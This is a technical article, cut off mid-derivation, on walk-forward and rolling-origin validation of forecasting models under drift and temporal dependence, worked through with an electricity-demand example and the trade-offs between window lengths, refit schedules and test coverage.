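# Walk-forward validation of learned predictors on non-stationary data

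## What an out-of-sample test estimates when data change over time

Walk-forward validation estimates how well a predictive model will do on future data. The analyst trains the model on the early part of a record, scores its predictions on the stretch that follows, then moves the dividing point forward and repeats the process. Each score is "out-of-sample", meaning that the model was not trained on the data used to compute it. Forecasters, economists, traders and machine-learning engineers all use some version of the method because the processes they model usually change over time, though it is not obvious what the scores estimate.

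### One example and its vocabulary

Suppose a grid operator has 1,500 days of records and wants to predict mean electricity demand over the coming ten days. Each day supplies one row of data. The row's *features* are things the operator knows that day, such as recent demand, the temperature and the day of the week. Its *label* is the quantity to predict. With $d_t$ for demand on day $t$, the label is

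$$y_t = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} d_{t+j}.$$

A *learned predictor* is any model, such as a linear regression or a neural network, whose parameters are fitted to past examples of features paired with labels. A *loss* function measures the error of a prediction against its label, for instance as the absolute difference in megawatts (MW).

The *training data* are the rows used to fit the model's parameters. Settings that fitting does not determine, such as how strongly to penalise large coefficients or how deep a decision tree may grow, are called *hyperparameters*. The analyst chooses them by comparing candidates on separate *validation data*. The best candidate's validation score tends to overstate its performance, because it was selected partly by luck. To avoid this bias, the analyst evaluates the final model on *test data* that were not used until every choice was final.

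The label horizon $H$ and the dependence scale $\tau$ describe how this record behaves in time. $H$ is the number of days until the true answer to a prediction arrives, here 10. On the evening of day 1,500, the newest complete row is therefore day 1,490, and the ten rows after it have features but no labels. Neighbouring labels also overlap, so those of days 700 and 701 share nine of their ten days of demand. $\tau$ measures how long a departure from normal lasts. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (2026), a paper on the trade-offs between validation schemes, recommends measuring it by the autocorrelation half-life, the time it takes for the correlation between a day and a later day to halve. In the example $\tau$ is about 5 days, so the correlation is 0.5 after five days, 0.25 after ten and about 0.06 after twenty. The operator knows $H$ from the label's definition but has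 to estimate $\tau$.

### Dependence and drift

Dependence means that rows close in time carry information about one another. Suppose demand has a fixed long-run mean, and 87 percent of any departure from it carries over to the next day, plus random noise. A cold snap that raises demand by 100 MW then leaves it, on average, about 50 MW high five days later. Consecutive days are strongly correlated, but the rule that generates them never changes, so a model that learned it in the first year would do as well in the fourth. Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, describe this as temporal dependence with a fixed concept, where the concept is the joint distribution that generates features and labels.

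Drift is a change in that distribution, and it can occur even when observations are independent. If a fair coin is flipped 500 times and then replaced with one that lands heads 60 percent of the time, the flips are still independent, but a forecaster who learned the odds from the first 500 will be wrong about the odds for later ones.

Drift and temporal dependence are harder to separate in a real record than in theory. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (2018) argues that any stream with drift also shows temporal dependence. The coin example helps explain why, since a forecaster who does not know when the swap happened can tell from recent flips which coin is probably in play, so past flips help predict the next one. Dependence can also be mistaken for drift, as when a long cold spell under fixed rules looks like a change of rules. Hinder,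 Vaquet and Hammer (2023) showed in *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* that the usual definitions of drift, which assume independent rows, need major modifications when rows depend on each other. The distinction still matters for validation because leaving out some days between training and test data weakens the dependence across the boundary but does nothing about drift.

Drift also comes in kinds, depending on which part of the distribution moves. Writing $X$ for features and $Y$ for labels, $P(X,Y) = P(Y|X)P(X) = P(X|Y)P(Y)$, and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track what students know, uses these factors to define three shifts:

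- **Drift in the inputs** (covariate shift): $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y|X)$ stays the same. Summers bring more very hot days, but a day at 35 degrees draws as much power as before.
- **Drift in the labels** (label shift): $P(Y)$ changes while $P(X|Y)$ stays the same. High-demand days become more common, and the weather on such days looks as it always did.
- **Drift in the relation** (concept drift in the narrow sense): $P(Y|X)$ changes while $P(X)$ stays the same. Households install heat pumps, and the same frost now draws more power.

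Drift in the relation $P(Y|X)$ is perhaps the hardest to handle, because that relation is what a predictor is trained to learn. Real changes rarely fit the strict definitions, though. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that the categories overlap, and by Bayes' rule a pure label shift will normally change $P(Y|X)$ as well.

Whether seasonal change counts as drift depends on the definition. Read and Žliobaitė reserve the word for changes that nobody could foresee, so they treat the yearly swing between summer and winter as part of the concept. Others call it recurring drift. A model with calendar features can learn the swing if the training data cover it.

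### Why shuffling the rows goes wrong

The standard way to score a predictor ignores time altogether. In random $k$-fold cross-validation the analyst shuffles the rows, cuts them into $k$ equal parts, trains on all but one part and scores the model on the part left out, then rotates until every part has had its turn. The estimate is the mean loss over all $n$ rows,

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(\hat f^{(-i)}(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

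where $\ell$ is the loss and $\hat f^{(-i)}$ is the model that trained without the part containing row $i$. The scheme is economical, since every row serves for both training and scoring.

Shuffled cross-validation relies on the rows being exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint probability unchanged. Independent draws from one fixed distribution have this property. When rows are exchangeable, a held-out row is related to the training rows in the same way a future row would be, so shuffling does no harm.

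Daily demand violates the assumption because its rows are dependent and its distribution drifts. If row 700 is in the left-out part of a five-fold split, the chance that at least one of rows 699 and 701 is in the training data is about 96 percent. Each of their labels shares nine days of demand with the label to predict, so a flexible model can score well on row 700 by doing little more than copying them. Drift adds another problem, because the model that predicts day 700 has also trained on days long after it, which no live model could do. The average score across folds describes, as Baranovski (2026) puts it in *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift*, a mixture of past distributions, often not the one the model will face. Shuffling often does little damage on stationary series, whose statistical properties stay constant. But Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison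 of machine learning model validation schemes*, found that even fairly small drift could give cross-validation the largest bias and variance of the schemes he tried.

### Testing in order of time

The obvious fix is to forecast each observation using only earlier data, and several fields have their own version of this. In statistics, Dawid's *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984) set out the "prequential" (predictive sequential) approach, which judges a forecasting method by comparing its one-step-ahead forecasts with what then happened. Dawid's later tutorial, *Prequential Analysis*, explains its advantage over cross-validation, where two observations can each contribute to the forecast of the other.

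Traders know the idea as walk-forward analysis, which Robert Pardo presented in his 1992 book *Design, Testing and Optimization of Trading Systems* and expanded in *The Evaluation and Optimization of Trading Strategies*. The trader tunes a strategy on one window of, say, 1,000 prices, records its results on the next 200, then shifts both windows forward by 200 prices and repeats. This tests the tuning procedure as well as the tuned strategy, unlike some other validation schemes that keep data in time order.

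Business and economic forecasters usually call walk-forward validation rolling-origin evaluation, where the origin is the last date whose data a forecast may use. Tashman (2000), in the review *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*, complained that researchers had paid attention to the choice of series and error measures but had never formally analysed how to set up the test. For a single series, he recommended rolling origins, refitting the coefficients as the origin moves, and more than one test period. The training window may grow with each step or slide forward at a fixed length.

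### Three questions for one set of scores

A run of time-ordered tests leaves one loss per test block, and usually someone averages them. People use that average to answer three questions that are easy to mix up:

1. **Next-period loss.** How large will the loss of the final model be when it goes live?
2. **Past average loss.** How large a loss would the whole procedure, refitting included, have had over the past test periods?
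3. **Ranking.** Which of the candidates will do best?

Take two candidates for the demand problem and suppose that they have these mean absolute errors, in MW, on five successive test blocks:

| Candidate | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 20 | 21 | 22 | 28 | 34 | 25 |
| Tree-based model | 27 | 27 | 26 | 25 | 25 | 26 |

The linear model's past average loss is 25 MW, but this is a poor forecast of its next-period loss, because the loss has been rising and was most recently 34 MW. Which model is better for the next period depends on what happened around block 4. If households have permanently changed their heating, the tree-based model is the better choice despite its higher average loss. If blocks 4 and 5 reflect a single unusual winter, the linear model is the better choice, in line with its lower average loss.

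Real data can favor either scoring on the latest fold alone or averaging all folds equally. Baranovski treated each period's data in two large public records as the whole population and drew samples from it, so that he could check which configuration (the model type, hyperparameters and anything else the analyst fixes before fitting) did best in the following period. In U.S. earnings data from 1975 to 2025, the best single predictor of hourly pay was sex through 1982 and education from 1983 on. With samples of 2,000 workers per year, scoring on the latest fold alone detected the change first, while an equal average of all folds took until 1990. In monthly flight-delay data from 2010 to 2025, the hour of departure was the best predictor in 137 of 186 months, and rivals led by small margins for a month or two. With samples of 2,000 flights per month, the equal average selected departure hour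 every time, while scoring on the latest fold repeatedly selected rivals whose leads did not last. The samples were drawn independently, so the results show the effect of drift without that of dependence.

Next-period loss is the hardest of the three to estimate. Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, describe the economist's standard exercise: from a record of length $T$, make $P$ forecasts at successive past dates, and compute the mean of their squared errors "with the hope that this sample average provides some information" about the expected accuracy of the forecast made today. Using the average as an estimate requires an assumption about how far the future can differ from the past. Baranovski uses an inequality that bounds the effect of such a difference. If the loss always lies between 0 and $M$, the expected loss of a fixed model under two distributions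 differs by at most $M$ times their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. This distance has to be assumed, because the next period has not yet produced any data from which to measure it. If losses are capped at 100 MW and the distance is only 0.1, a model with an expected loss of 25 MW in the past could have an expected loss anywhere from 15 to 35 MW in the next period.

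Which forecast is more accurate can also depend on current conditions. The tree-based model might, for example, be more accurate only in cold spells. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, distinguished which forecast was more accurate on average from which will be more accurate at a given future date, and proposed a decision rule that uses current information to choose a forecast for that date.

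Even without drift, a validation score is a weaker measure of the final model's error than most users assume. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved for ordinary least squares that cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to many training sets from the same population. Given the features, the estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error, so an estimate from another data set with the same features and freshly drawn labels would be just as good. The gap between the average error and the fitted model's error is small in a linear model with few coefficients and many rows, and with 1,500 days of demand data, drift is probably the larger worry. This limitation is more obvious in walk-forward tests, because each block is used to score a different fitted model and none of them is the one that goes live.

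Ranking can be much easier than estimating a loss. Wager (2019), in *Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection*, simulated 1,600 independent rows a thousand times and compared two tree-based methods, random forests and boosting. Forests were clearly more accurate, yet across the simulations the two sets of cross-validation errors were nearly indistinguishable. Within each simulation, however, the difference between the two errors consistently favoured forests. The reason lies in how the estimate for a method $A$ breaks up,

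$$\widehat{\mathrm{CV}}(A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i - \mu(X_i)\big)^2 + 2Z(A) + \Delta^2(A),$$

where $\mu$ is the best possible predictor, $\Delta^2(A)$ is the extra error of the method and $Z(A)$ is a small cross-term. The sum on the right is pure noise in the labels. It fluctuates by an amount of order $n^{-1/2}$, while $\Delta^2(A)$ shrinks like $n^{-2\gamma}$ for some $\gamma$ between 1/4 and 1/2. With $n = 1{,}600$ and $\gamma = 0.4$ these orders are 0.025 and 0.003, so the noise drowns the part that depends on the method. But the noise is the same for both methods, and subtraction removes it.

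That result holds only for methods that learn more slowly than the $n^{-1/2}$ rate of a simple, correctly specified model. When two candidates both reach that rate, as the best parametric model and a slightly overfitting rival do, standard cross-validation has a fixed chance of picking the wrong one however much data arrive, according to *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025). Subtraction also doesn't help against drift that favours one candidate over the other, as the switch from sex to education did.

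In forecasting, too, a validation scheme can estimate loss poorly and still select good models. *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compared time-ordered cross-validation with schemes that hold out whole series, for models that learn from many series at once. The time-ordered scheme estimated loss most accurately. One of the series-wise schemes, K-MC-CV, was among the two worst at estimating loss but had the lowest regret, which is the extra loss from deploying the chosen model instead of the best one. The schemes identified the best of ten candidates only 15.2 to 36.4 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a random pick.

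*The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* makes the same distinction in its practical advice. It recommends comparing or tuning models on credibly stationary data with a form of $k$-fold that removes training rows close to the test data. It recommends walk-forward tests with a growing training set when reporting expected live performance or when drift is a serious concern. For these tests, it recommends reporting each fold's loss against the size of its training set instead of a single average.

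## Laying out the splits: expanding window, rolling window and single hold-out

Before fitting anything, the analyst has to settle which rows each model trains on and which rows test it. Four numbers fix the layout. For a record of $T$ rows, 1,500 in the grid operator's case, they are:

1. The *first training length* $w$ is the number of rows in the first training set. The operator takes 750 days, a little over two years, so that even the smallest training set contains every season twice.
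2. The *test block length* $b$ is the number of rows that score each split. The operator takes 150 days.
3. The *step size* $s$ is the distance the split point moves from one split to the next. With $s = b = 150$, the test blocks sit end to end.
4. The *refit interval* $r$ is the number of rows between one fitting of the model and the next. It is also 150 here, so each block gets one freshly fitted model.

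The number of splits follows from these:

$$m = \left\lfloor \frac{T - w - b}{s} \right\rfloor + 1 = \frac{1500 - 750 - 150}{150} + 1 = 5.$$

The forecast origin of split $i$ is the last row available for training, $o_i = w + (i-1)s$, and the test block runs from row $o_i + 1$ to row $o_i + b$. The operator's five blocks therefore start on days 751, 901, 1,051, 1,201 and 1,351, and the last one ends on day 1,500. After scoring all five, the operator fits the same configuration to all 1,500 rows and deploys the resulting model.

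With a ten-day label horizon, the operator can't score the fifth block in full until day 1,510. The operator also has to drop the training rows just before each test block whose labels overlap the test period. The training sizes in this section include those rows, so the actual sizes are slightly smaller.

### Four ways to place the rows

Several layouts can use the same origins. They differ in how far back the training rows go and how far forward the test rows go.

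| Layout | Training rows | Test rows | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding window | 1 to $o_i$ | $o_i+1$ to $o_i+b$ | Trains on 750, 900, 1,050, 1,200 and 1,350 days |
| Rolling window | $o_i-w+1$ to $o_i$ | $o_i+1$ to $o_i+b$ | Trains on 750 days each time; the last split uses days 601 to 1,350 |
| Rolling origin, all later data | 1 to $o_i$ | $o_i+1$ to $T$ | Tests on 750, 600, 450, 300 and 150 days |
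| Single last-block hold-out | 1 to $T-b$ | $T-b+1$ to $T$ | Trains on 1,350 days, tests on 150 |

The choice between the expanding and the rolling window depends mostly on how fast old rows go out of date, which the next section covers.

Schnaubelt reserves the name "rolling origin" for the layout that scores each model on all the data after its origin. It gives the newest rows the most weight because they appear in every test set. Averaging the loss within each split and then across the five splits gives the last 150 days about 46 percent of the total weight and days 751 to 900 only 4 percent. The extra weight on recent data is useful if the near future will resemble the recent past. But much of the score on those recent days comes from models whose training data ended long before. For instance, the first model trains on data through day 750 and is tested on days as late as day 1,500.

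The single hold-out takes the least compute because the model is fitted once and tested on one block, but the result then depends entirely on one stretch of time. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026) used monthly refits over at least a year of test data for two of its datasets, and a static split for a third, with a test period of 8 August to 31 December 2014. Testing on that period would not reveal that a model does badly in spring.

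Schnaubelt's simulations show when a hold-out is good enough. He generated 1,000 artificial series of 10,000 points for each kind of drift, gave every validation scheme the first 80 percent, and compared its estimate with the model's actual loss on the rest. He measured loss as the share of variance that the model leaves unexplained. For linear regression, the mean squared errors of the estimates, multiplied by 100, were:

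| Scheme | Stationary series | Coefficients follow a random walk |
|---|---|---|
| Hold-out, last 10 percent | 0.087 | 0.94 |
| Hold-out, last 30 percent | 0.046 | 1.43 |
| Expanding window, 10 splits | 0.035 | 1.58 |
| Rolling origin, all later data, 10 splits | 0.042 | 1.20 |

On stationary series, the expanding window was the most accurate of these and the short hold-out the least, because more test data reduces noise. When the coefficients drifted, the order nearly reversed, and the short hold-out was the most accurate because it tested only on the data closest to the future. Neither result determines which split will be most accurate on a real record, because nobody knows its drift in advance.

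### Software defaults and overlapping blocks

*TimeSeriesSplit*, from the Python library scikit-learn, produces an expanding window by default. Its default test block size is the number of rows divided by one more than the number of splits, rounded down. With 1,500 days and five splits, each test block is 250 days, and the first model also trains on only 250 days, less than a year. Setting `test_size=150` reproduces the operator's layout, and adding `max_train_size=750` turns it into a rolling window.

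The step size can also be shorter than the test block, so that the blocks overlap. *NeuralProphet* (2021), which introduced the forecasting tool of the same name, uses five test blocks of 10 percent of the data each and moves the origin by 5 percent at a time, so the blocks together cover the last 30 percent. On the operator's record this would mean $w = 1{,}050$, $b = 150$ and $s = 75$. It would yield 750 scored predictions, as many as the operator's own layout, but on only 450 distinct days, 300 of which would be counted twice.

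Singh, Ogunfunmi and Das (2026), in *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics*, forecast U.S. Treasury yields with a first training window of 1,044 business days, test blocks of 15 days and a step of 5, re-estimating the models at every step. A typical day therefore appears in three test blocks. This suits a forecaster who issues a new 15-day forecast every week and wants to score each one. However, the overlap adds forecasts without adding new days of evidence, so the number of splits is a poor guide to how much the test has established.

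### How often to refit, and how long a block should be

In the simplest layout the operator refits once per test block, but nothing requires this. The model that predicts day $t$ last trained on data through day

$$o(t) = w + r\left\lfloor \frac{t - w - 1}{r} \right\rfloor.$$

With $r = 150$, the newest training row is one day old at the start of each block and 150 days old at the end, or about 75 days on average. With $r = 30$, the average age falls to about 15 days. If the operator plans to refit the live model every month, a test with one fit per 150-day block evaluates a staler model than the one that will run. If the operator plans to refit twice a year, monthly refits in the test would overstate live performance.

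Tashman distinguished *updating*, which feeds new observations to the model as inputs while its coefficients stay fixed, from *recalibration*, which estimates the coefficients again. The operator's model can use yesterday's demand as a feature every day without being refitted. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) notes that traditional statistical forecasting models are usually recalibrated at each origin, while machine-learning models are usually updated daily and retrained only occasionally.

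The evidence so far suggests that the refit interval often matters less than people expect. In *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) varied it separately from the step size, moving the origin forward one period at a time over a year-long test period while refitting anywhere from every week to never. He used ten models, each trained jointly on thousands of retail sales series. On daily Walmart data, the error of point forecasts barely changed for most models, and it rose by less than 5 percent even with no refitting. On a weekly dataset, less frequent refitting improved accuracy.

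This does not justify skipping refits. Prediction intervals got worse on the daily data as refits became rarer. Zanotti also attributes the stability to demand patterns without strong trends or drift, so results could be quite different for a grid where households are switching to heat pumps.

*ML-Based Bidding Price Prediction for Pay-As-Bid Ancillary Services Markets* (2025) offers similar evidence from the German control reserve market, where grid operators buy standby power. Weekly and monthly refits changed revenue only marginally, and helped some models while hurting others. The paper attributes this to the small amount of new data, since refitting could add only the test period, one-seventh of the dataset, to the training data. The result is less reassuring for the operator, whose training set grows by 80 percent between the first split and the last. The paper did not test daily refits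 because it estimated that they would take about 30 times the resources of monthly ones.

It is therefore sensible to set $r$ to the planned live schedule first, then choose $b$ for convenient reporting. A 150-day block can contain five monthly refits. If that takes too much compute, the operator can run the monthly schedule on one or two blocks and check whether the loss changes. The schedule used is part of the result. Lis, Ślepaczuk and Sakowski (2026), in *Information Flow and Market Risk*, tested volatility forecasts on five chronological blocks and list their sparse refits among the conditions on which their conclusions depend.

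If the data are seasonal, the test period as a whole should also cover at least one full year. Zanotti chose 364 days so that no single season could determine the result. The operator's 750 test days are enough, but a single 150-day block is not. If day 1 was 1 January, the third block runs from mid-November to mid-April and the fourth from mid-April to mid-September, so their losses may differ because of the season rather than training size or drift.

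### Why no layout can train on most of the data and also test on most of it

The operator tests on half of its record, and its smallest training set is the other half. In *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, Jiayu Li uses a simple counting argument to prove that the operator cannot increase both the test share and the smallest training set at once.

Let $\alpha$ be the size of the smallest training set as a fraction of the record, and $\beta$ the fraction of rows that appear in at least one test block. If every split trains only on rows that come before its test block, then

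$$\alpha + \beta \leq 1.$$

For the proof, let $p$ be the earliest row that any split tests. All tested rows lie between $p$ and $T$, so there are at most $T - p + 1$ of them, and $\beta T \leq T - p + 1$. The split that tests row $p$ can train only on the $p - 1$ rows before it, so the smallest training set has at most $p - 1$ rows, and $\alpha T \leq p - 1$. Adding the two inequalities gives $(\alpha + \beta)T \leq T$.

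The argument holds for any model, loss or dataset. With a label horizon of $H$ rows, the most recent labels before a test block are not yet known, so the limit tightens to $1 - H/T$, which is 0.993 for the operator.

Expanding windows reach the limit. The operator has $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.5$, and no other time-ordered layout can raise one without lowering the other. A single hold-out of the last 750 days has exactly the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, since its only training set is also the walk-forward test's smallest. The advantage of several splits shows up in the average training set. With $m$ equal blocks of length $b = \beta T/m$ that end at row $T$, split $j$ trains on $T - (m - j + 1)b$ rows, and averaging over the splits gives a mean training fraction of

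$$\bar\alpha = 1 - \frac{m+1}{2m}\,\beta.$$

With $m = 5$ test blocks covering a fraction $\beta = 0.5$ of the data, the expanding window trains on an average of 0.7 of the data, or 1,050 days. The single 750-day hold-out ($m = 1$) trains on 0.5, as does a 750-day rolling window with any number of blocks. Most of the expanding window's gain comes from the first few splits. Going from five blocks to fifty raises its mean only from 0.70 to 0.745, and the mean approaches $1 - \beta/2 = 0.75$ as the blocks get smaller.

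### The pessimism this causes

A model's *learning curve*, $L(n)$, is its expected loss as a function of the number of training rows $n$, and it usually falls as $n$ grows. Every model in a walk-forward test trains on fewer rows than the final model, so on stationary data their average loss tends to overstate the final model's loss.

Suppose that the operator measures loss as the unexplained share of variance and that a flexible model, say a large ensemble of trees, has the learning curve $L(n) = 0.10 + 30/n$. The first term is the loss that no amount of data would remove, and the second is the cost of estimating the model from a finite sample. A simpler model has a higher floor but learns faster, with $0.115 + 10/n$. Without drift or noise, the five splits give these losses:

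| Test block | Training days | Flexible model | Simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 751–900 | 750 | 0.1400 | 0.1283 |
| Days 901–1,050 | 900 | 0.1333 | 0.1261 |
| Days 1,051–1,200 | 1,050 | 0.1286 | 0.1245 |
| Days 1,201–1,350 | 1,200 | 0.1250 | 0.1233 |
| Days 1,351–1,500 | 1,350 | 0.1222 | 0.1224 |
| Average of the five | 1,050 | 0.1298 | 0.1249 |
| Final model | 1,500 | 0.1200 | 0.1217 |

The flexible model's walk-forward loss averages about 0.130, while the model that goes live has a loss of 0.120. The average is also slightly higher than the loss at the average training size, 0.1286, because loss falls fastest at small training sizes and the early splits raise the mean.

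Overstating the loss by 8 percent matters more when the operator uses the averages to choose between models. The simple model is clearly better on average and wins four of the five splits, but the flexible model is better at 1,500 days. A short training set raises the flexible model's loss more, so a test made mostly of short training sets favours the simple model. Schnaubelt found a similar difference in simulation, where random forests gained more from longer series than linear regression or a small neural network did.

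The size of the effect depends heavily on the first training length. With the flexible model's curve, different layouts would report the following:

| First window | Test blocks | Days tested | Mean training days | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (the library default for five splits) | 5 of 250 days | 1,250 | 750 | 0.155 |
| 300 | 8 of 150 days | 1,200 | 825 | 0.146 |
| 750 | 5 of 150 days | 750 | 1,050 | 0.130 |
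| 1,350 | 1 of 150 days | 150 | 1,350 | 0.122 |

The last row comes closest to 0.120, but it rests on a single 150-day block. Testing on fewer days makes the estimate noisier and can miss whole conditions. Suppose we want to estimate the average loss over the entire record, and the loss on the untested days could be higher by $\Delta$ without any sign of it in the tested days. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* proves that any estimate from the tested days alone then has a worst-case expected error of at least $(1-\beta)\Delta/2$, where $\beta$ is the fraction of days tested. With one 150-day block, $\beta$ is 0.1, so a $\Delta$ of 0.04 gives a bound of 0.018, which is larger than the pessimism the operator was trying to avoid. With the 750-day test, the bound is 0.010.

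The pessimistic bias of an expanding-window estimate can be small. In Schnaubelt's stationary simulations, with 8,000 rows available for validation, the squared bias for linear regression was about 4 percent of the variance. The bias matters more for short records and models that need a lot of data. Some learners get worse with more data over some range of training set sizes, and for them the estimate can be optimistic instead.

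### Plotting loss against training size

The five losses in the table contain more information than their average, because they trace out part of the learning curve. If the operator assumes the form $a + c/n$, the first and last splits of the flexible model are enough to find the two constants:

$$c = \frac{0.1400 - 0.1222}{1/750 - 1/1350} \approx 30, \qquad a = 0.1400 - \frac{30}{750} = 0.10.$$

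Extending the curve to 1,500 days gives 0.120, which is correct. Doing the same for the simple model would show the two curves crossing at about 1,333 days, so the operator would choose the flexible model. Real fold losses are noisy, so a curve through five of them is only a rough guide, but it still shows whether one model is improving quickly while the other has levelled off.

Drift is mixed into the plot, though, because each training size comes with its own test period. Schnaubelt derived an approximation that separates the two influences for a simple process in which each value depends on the previous one with a slowly changing coefficient $\phi$. The share of variance that a fitted model explains is roughly

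$$R^2 \approx \phi_v^2 - \left(\phi_v - \phi_t + c_t\right)^2 - \frac{1 - \phi_t^2}{n},$$

where $\phi_v$ is the coefficient at the test date, $\phi_t$ is its value at the middle of the training data, and $c_t$ is a correction for uneven change within the training data. The last term is the estimation error, which shrinks as $n$ grows. The middle term is the penalty for having learned an outdated relation. In an expanding window it can grow at the same time, because the middle of the training data falls further behind the test block: about 375 days before the first origin in the example, and 675 days before the fifth.

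Drift can cancel the benefit of extra training data. Suppose it adds 0.004 to the flexible model's loss with every block after the first. The five losses become 0.1400, 0.1373, 0.1366, 0.1370 and 0.1382. The plot is almost flat even though the extra data helped at every step, so the operator might wrongly conclude that more data had stopped helping and miss the steady deterioration from drift. Conversely, a run of easy test periods would make the curve fall for reasons unrelated to sample size, and the operator might credit the extra data.

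One way to check is to fit the model for the fifth block twice, once on all 1,350 earlier days and once on a random half of them. Both training sets span the same dates and both models are tested on the same days, so drift between blocks does not affect the comparison. Neighbouring days carry much of the same information, so 675 scattered days are usually more informative than 675 consecutive ones, and the check will tend to understate how much a longer record helps.

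## How much history to train on when the data drift

Old rows reduce the noise in a model's estimates but bias them toward conditions that no longer hold. For a model that learns a single number, a formula gives the best age at which to drop rows.

### Noise against outdated rows

Suppose the operator has subtracted the effects of weather and calendar from daily demand, and that what remains on day $t$ is a slowly moving level plus noise:

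$$y_t = \mu_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mu_t = \mu_{t-1} + \eta_t.$$

The noise $\varepsilon_t$ has variance 1, the daily step $\eta_t$ has variance $q$, and all draws are independent. The level follows a random walk, so it moves a little each day in a random direction, with no tendency to return. If the noise has a standard deviation of 30 MW, one unit of squared error is 900 MW². With $q = 0.0003$, the level then moves about 0.5 MW on a typical day and about 10 MW over a typical year, which is hard to see under noise three times as large.

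The operator estimates today's level $\mu_T$ by the mean of the last $k$ rows. The noise in those rows contributes $1/k$ to the expected squared error. The rest comes from drift. Rows older than $s$ days do not contain the step that the level took $s$ days ago, and there are $k - s$ such rows in the window, so the mean misses a fraction $(k-s)/k$ of that step. Summing over all the steps gives

$$q\sum_{s=1}^{k-1}\left(\frac{k-s}{k}\right)^2 = \frac{q(k-1)(2k-1)}{6k} \approx \frac{qk}{3}.$$

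The total error is therefore about $1/k + qk/3$. Its derivative, $-1/k^2 + q/3$, is zero at

$$k^* = \sqrt{3/q},$$

where the two parts are equal. For $q = 0.0003$ the best window is 100 rows.

| Training rows | Error from noise | Error from drift | Total | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.0400 | 0.0025 | 0.0425 | 6.2 MW |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 | 4.2 MW |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 0.0400 | 0.0425 | 6.2 MW |
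| 1,000 (expanding window) | 0.0010 | 0.1000 | 0.1010 | 9.5 MW |

The noise in the day being forecast adds 1 to the error in every row of the table. The operator would see a mean squared error of 1.020 with the best window and 1.101 with the expanding one, a difference of about 8 percent. The expanding window also keeps getting worse as the record grows, because its drift error has no upper limit.

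A window twice or half the best length raises the total only from 0.020 to 0.025, so the operator needs to get the length right only to within about a factor of two.

Two features of real problems lengthen the best window. The first is model size. If a model's estimation error is $c/k$ instead of $1/k$, the best window becomes $\sqrt{3c/q}$. In the previous section's example, $c$ was 30 for the flexible model and 10 for the simple one, so under the same drift the flexible model's best window would be 1.7 times as long. Comparing the two at the same window length would put at least one of them at a disadvantage.

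The other is dependence between rows. If 87 percent of any departure from the level carries over to the next day, as in the demand example, the mean of a long window has about 14.4 times the noise variance it would have if the rows were independent. The best window for estimating the level is then $\sqrt{14.4}$ times as long, or about 380 rows.

### Fading weights

A rolling window treats a row that is 99 days old as fully valid and a row that is 100 days old as worthless. Exponential weighting replaces the cliff with a slope. A row of age $i$ gets weight $\lambda^i$, with $\lambda$ slightly below 1, and the operator fits the model by minimising

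$$\sum_{t \le T} \lambda^{T-t}\,\ell\big(f(x_t), y_t\big).$$

Most training libraries accept one weight per row, so this works for trees and neural networks as well as for a simple mean.

The usual measure of how much data the weights leave is the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$. For exponential weights and a long record it equals $(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$, and the noise part of the error is its reciprocal. The weighted mean misses a fraction $\lambda^s$ of the step taken $s$ days ago, so the drift part is $q\lambda^2/(1-\lambda^2)$. When $\lambda$ is close to 1,

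$$\text{error} \approx \frac{1-\lambda}{2} + \frac{q}{2(1-\lambda)},$$

which is smallest at $1-\lambda \approx \sqrt{q}$ and there equals about $\sqrt{q}$. With $q = 0.0003$ that means $\lambda = 0.983$, an effective sample of about 115 rows and weights that halve every 40 days. The error is 0.017, some 13 percent below the best rolling window's 0.020. For a random walk observed with independent noise, no other weighting of a long record does better.

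That optimality belongs to the random walk. Other kinds of drift change which old rows are worth having.

### Steady trends and sudden breaks

If the level instead rises steadily by $b$ a day, the mean of $k$ rows lags behind by about $bk/2$. The error is $1/k + b^2k^2/4$, which is smallest at $k = (2/b^2)^{1/3}$. If the level rises by one noise standard deviation (30 MW) over the 1,500 days, the best window is 165 rows.

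If a longer record of $T$ rows spread the same total rise over more days, the best window would grow as $T^{2/3}$. Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014), in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, proved this rate for regressions whose coefficients change smoothly. They point out that a forecaster cannot choose a window from the rate alone, because the constant in front of it is unknown. The rate also depends on the change per row slowing as the record gets longer. If the daily slope stays the same, the best window does not grow.

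A sudden break moves the level once, by an amount $\delta$, and then leaves it alone. The obvious response is to train only on rows from after the break. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that this is often wrong. With $v_1$ rows from before the break and $v_2$ from after it, the error of the mean is

$$\delta^2\left(\frac{v_1}{v_1+v_2}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{v_1+v_2}.$$

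The first old row adds almost no bias, because the bias term grows with the square of the old rows' share, but it reduces the noise straight away. For this simple case their formula for the best share of old rows is

$$\frac{v_1}{v_1+v_2} = \frac{1}{2\delta^2 v_2},$$

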